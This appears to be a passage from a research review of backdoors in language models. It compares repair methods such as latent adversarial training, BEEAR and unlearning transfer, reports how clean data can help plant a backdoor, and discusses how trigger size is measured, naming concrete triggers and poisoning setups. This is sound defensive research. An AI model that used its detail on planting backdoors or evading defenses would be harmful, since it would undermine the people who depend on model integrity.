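Their results on backdoors were mixed. They planted eight keyword triggers in Llama-2-7B-chat that each produced a nonsense string, then trained the model further on clean text. On one dataset, latent training balanced forgetting the triggers and preserving normal performance better than perturbing the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the model's input, but on another dataset with the same triggers it did worse.

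Either method strengthened the backdoors under some settings. Randomly perturbing the activations sometimes did too, even though it involves no search for prompts or harmful changes. Learning to reject near misses therefore can't be the only way that further training strengthens a backdoor.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed the perturbations at a particular behaviour. Their inner search is

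min over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

where ỹ is a harmful answer. The model then learns to prefer a harmless answer despite the perturbation. The defender needs examples of harmful text but not the trigger.

The test covered five language models with keyword backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. The comparison method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Some runs also included approximate triggers that a competition team had reconstructed. The table gives safety scores for answers to prompts containing the real trigger, with higher scores meaning safer answers.

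| Trigger | Before repair | DPO | DPO with approximate triggers | DPO with latent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | −4.18 | 2.66 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 0.59 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | −4.04 | 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | −4.41 | 2.52 |

In the fifth model, DPO scored −12.71 without approximate triggers and −12.74 with them. Approximate triggers helped in two of the five models and made little difference in the other three. Since they are a kind of near miss, this is some evidence that training on near misses doesn't usually strengthen a backdoor.

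Latent training raised every score in the table much further, and it lowered general knowledge scores by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. But the backdoors still had some effect. One model scored 0.00 with its trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", and 3.95 without it. This evidence doesn't fully support Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that their method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. None of the five models came from that study, and all had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

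### One shared shift for every prompt

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, use a single perturbation for all prompts, as I-BAU does for images. They compared activations with and without the trigger in several backdoored models and found that each trigger moved the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. BEEAR alternates two steps:

1. Find one shift δ, added to the activations of the last few tokens, that makes harmful answers likely and safe answers unlikely across many harmful requests.
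2. Train the model to give safe answers despite δ, and to keep giving good answers to ordinary requests.

In seven models that complied with harmful requests when triggered, attack success fell from between 82% and 99% to less than 10%. An eighth model reproduced the backdoor based on the year. With the trigger, it wrote unsafe code on eight of 17 tasks before the repair and on none afterwards, but this was a small test. Zeng and colleagues also gave the defender unsafe code from the dataset used to build the backdoor, though not the same examples, whereas a real defender would have to guess what the attacker wanted.

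BEEAR was also compared with a method that searches for a string that produces harmful answers when added to the end of many different prompts, then trains the model to resist that string. The real trigger was 12 tokens long.

| Repair | Attack success, trigger at the end | Attack success, trigger at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.83% | 90.00% |
| Training on 3 added tokens | 41.66% | 87.50% |
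| Training on 12 added tokens | 6.55% | 79.16% |
| BEEAR | 5.00% | 8.33% |

Training on added text worked well only when the text matched the trigger in length and position. This is much like Gao and colleagues' finding that image perturbations must disrupt the particular trigger. BEEAR avoids the problem because triggers with different words and positions can produce similar shifts inside the model.

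Later tests found attacks that BEEAR largely fails to stop. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) reports that, on a news dataset, BEEAR reduced the success rate of attacks using mislabelled poison from nearly 100% to between 7% and 16%, depending on the trigger. Attacks using correctly labelled poison still succeeded 87% to 91% of the time. Another defence, RepGuard, worked better against correctly labelled poison than mislabelled poison. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that BEEAR offers almost no protection against EmbedX, an attack that constrains the backdoor's effect on the model's embeddings.

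*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) also supports the idea of a shared shift. It compared word, style and sentence-structure triggers that all made a model answer harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the shifts from different kinds of trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. A defender can use this similarity by planting a backdoor with a known trigger and then training it away, which also weakens the unknown backdoor.

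*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) found similar transfer between backdoors with different behaviours. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore a trigger for German also suppressed one for French. Training on text without any trigger had no such effect. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly remained when others were removed. A training prompt may therefore help more if it activates the same internal mechanism as the unknown trigger than if it contains similar words.

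### Clean data that creates a backdoor

All these methods try to weaken a backdoor that already works. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can also help create one. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that was told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for a list included the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 similar lists from the original model, requested without the name, the fine-tuned model gave German answers to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael. It still answered in English when the prompt gave another name or none.

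Longer training doesn't explain the result, because the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. The added data also had to resemble the poisoned lists. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean lists with general instructions, the effect disappeared.

The effect extends to image classifiers. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The training data also contained unpatched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with correct labels. The network then classified 9.8% of patched test 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the training data raised that share to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered it to 6.2%.

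The explanation is that the poison alone is ambiguous. The network can attribute the label 7 to the patch or to the shapes of the digits 0 to 4. Clean digits with those shapes and other labels rule out the second explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this as a regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c) )

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and rises to 0.76 when 100,000 closely matched clean examples are added. These constants were chosen to illustrate the pattern, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72% is not a test of the model.

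Sticker backdoors grow stronger under adversarial training for a related reason, since in both cases training makes a competing explanation less useful.

### Is this the same as learning to reject near misses?

In both effects, the model is trained on examples that lack the trigger and the bad behaviour, and it learns to connect the behaviour more closely with the trigger. However, Clarke and colleagues' clean data resembles the poisoned task and contains nothing like the trigger, whereas the prompts in *Sleeper Agents* could resemble the trigger itself. The clean data made the trigger work, while adversarial training narrowed the set of prompts that activated an existing backdoor.

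Clarke and colleagues provide little evidence of such narrowing. Most of their control prompts used unrelated names, but one experiment tested an approximate trigger, a system prompt resembling the one that accompanied examples of cheating on tasks. The clean data strengthened the backdoor in that experiment, but the approximate trigger still partly activated it. With 20% of the data poisoned, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 15.7% of the time with the real trigger and 9.5% with the approximate one. The untrained model did so 5.0% of the time with the approximate trigger.

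*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a controlled test of near misses. To confine an unwanted behaviour to prompts containing the correct password, the researchers included good answers paired with incorrect passwords in the training data. They then tested nine incorrect passwords and three altered versions of the correct one. Even the most effective of these twelve produced much less of the behaviour than the correct password.

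Contrast can therefore both create a backdoor and sharpen its trigger, but the evidence for these two effects comes from different experiments. Researchers could test them together by adding near misses to Clarke and colleagues' training mixture, then measuring how often the real trigger and new near misses activate the backdoor.

### Measuring trigger size in text

Length is the simplest measure of a text trigger. Zeng and colleagues' triggers ranged from two to 60 tokens, but the longest was not the hardest to remove. Length is also a poor guide to how noticeable a trigger is, since a natural paragraph may attract less attention than one strange word. It does affect how often a trigger activates by accident. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), one-word triggers activated on about 1% of ordinary requests and two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%.

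Class distance measures how small a trigger can be, but another approach measures how far a prompt can depart from the planted trigger and still activate the backdoor. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) tested models trained on the trigger "James Bond". "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" still worked some of the time, but reversing the two words greatly reduced attack success.

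The size of the shift in activations looks more like a pixel norm, and BEEAR already searches for a shared shift. But Casper and colleagues found the size of such perturbations hard to interpret, and the scale of activations can differ between layers and models. There are also shifts that no prompt can produce, so finding a small harmful shift doesn't prove that a working text trigger exists.

A closer equivalent of class distance would be the smallest number of added tokens that produces a chosen behaviour on at least 90% of prompts. The added-text method that Zeng and colleagues compared with BEEAR does much of this search, but they fixed the length at 3 or 12 tokens and did not look for the minimum. The method also took about 200 times as much computation as BEEAR.

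The maximum trigger length in text would depend on the behaviour. An image trigger reaches its limit when it changes what the picture shows. In text, the instruction "Answer in German" makes German the correct response, so the maximum for that behaviour is only a few tokens. A behaviour that the model should refuse under any instruction has no such limit. None of these studies measures the shortest working trigger before and after adversarial training on clean data, so they don't show whether this training makes natural triggers longer in text, as it makes them larger in images, or how far short of the maximum the triggers remain.
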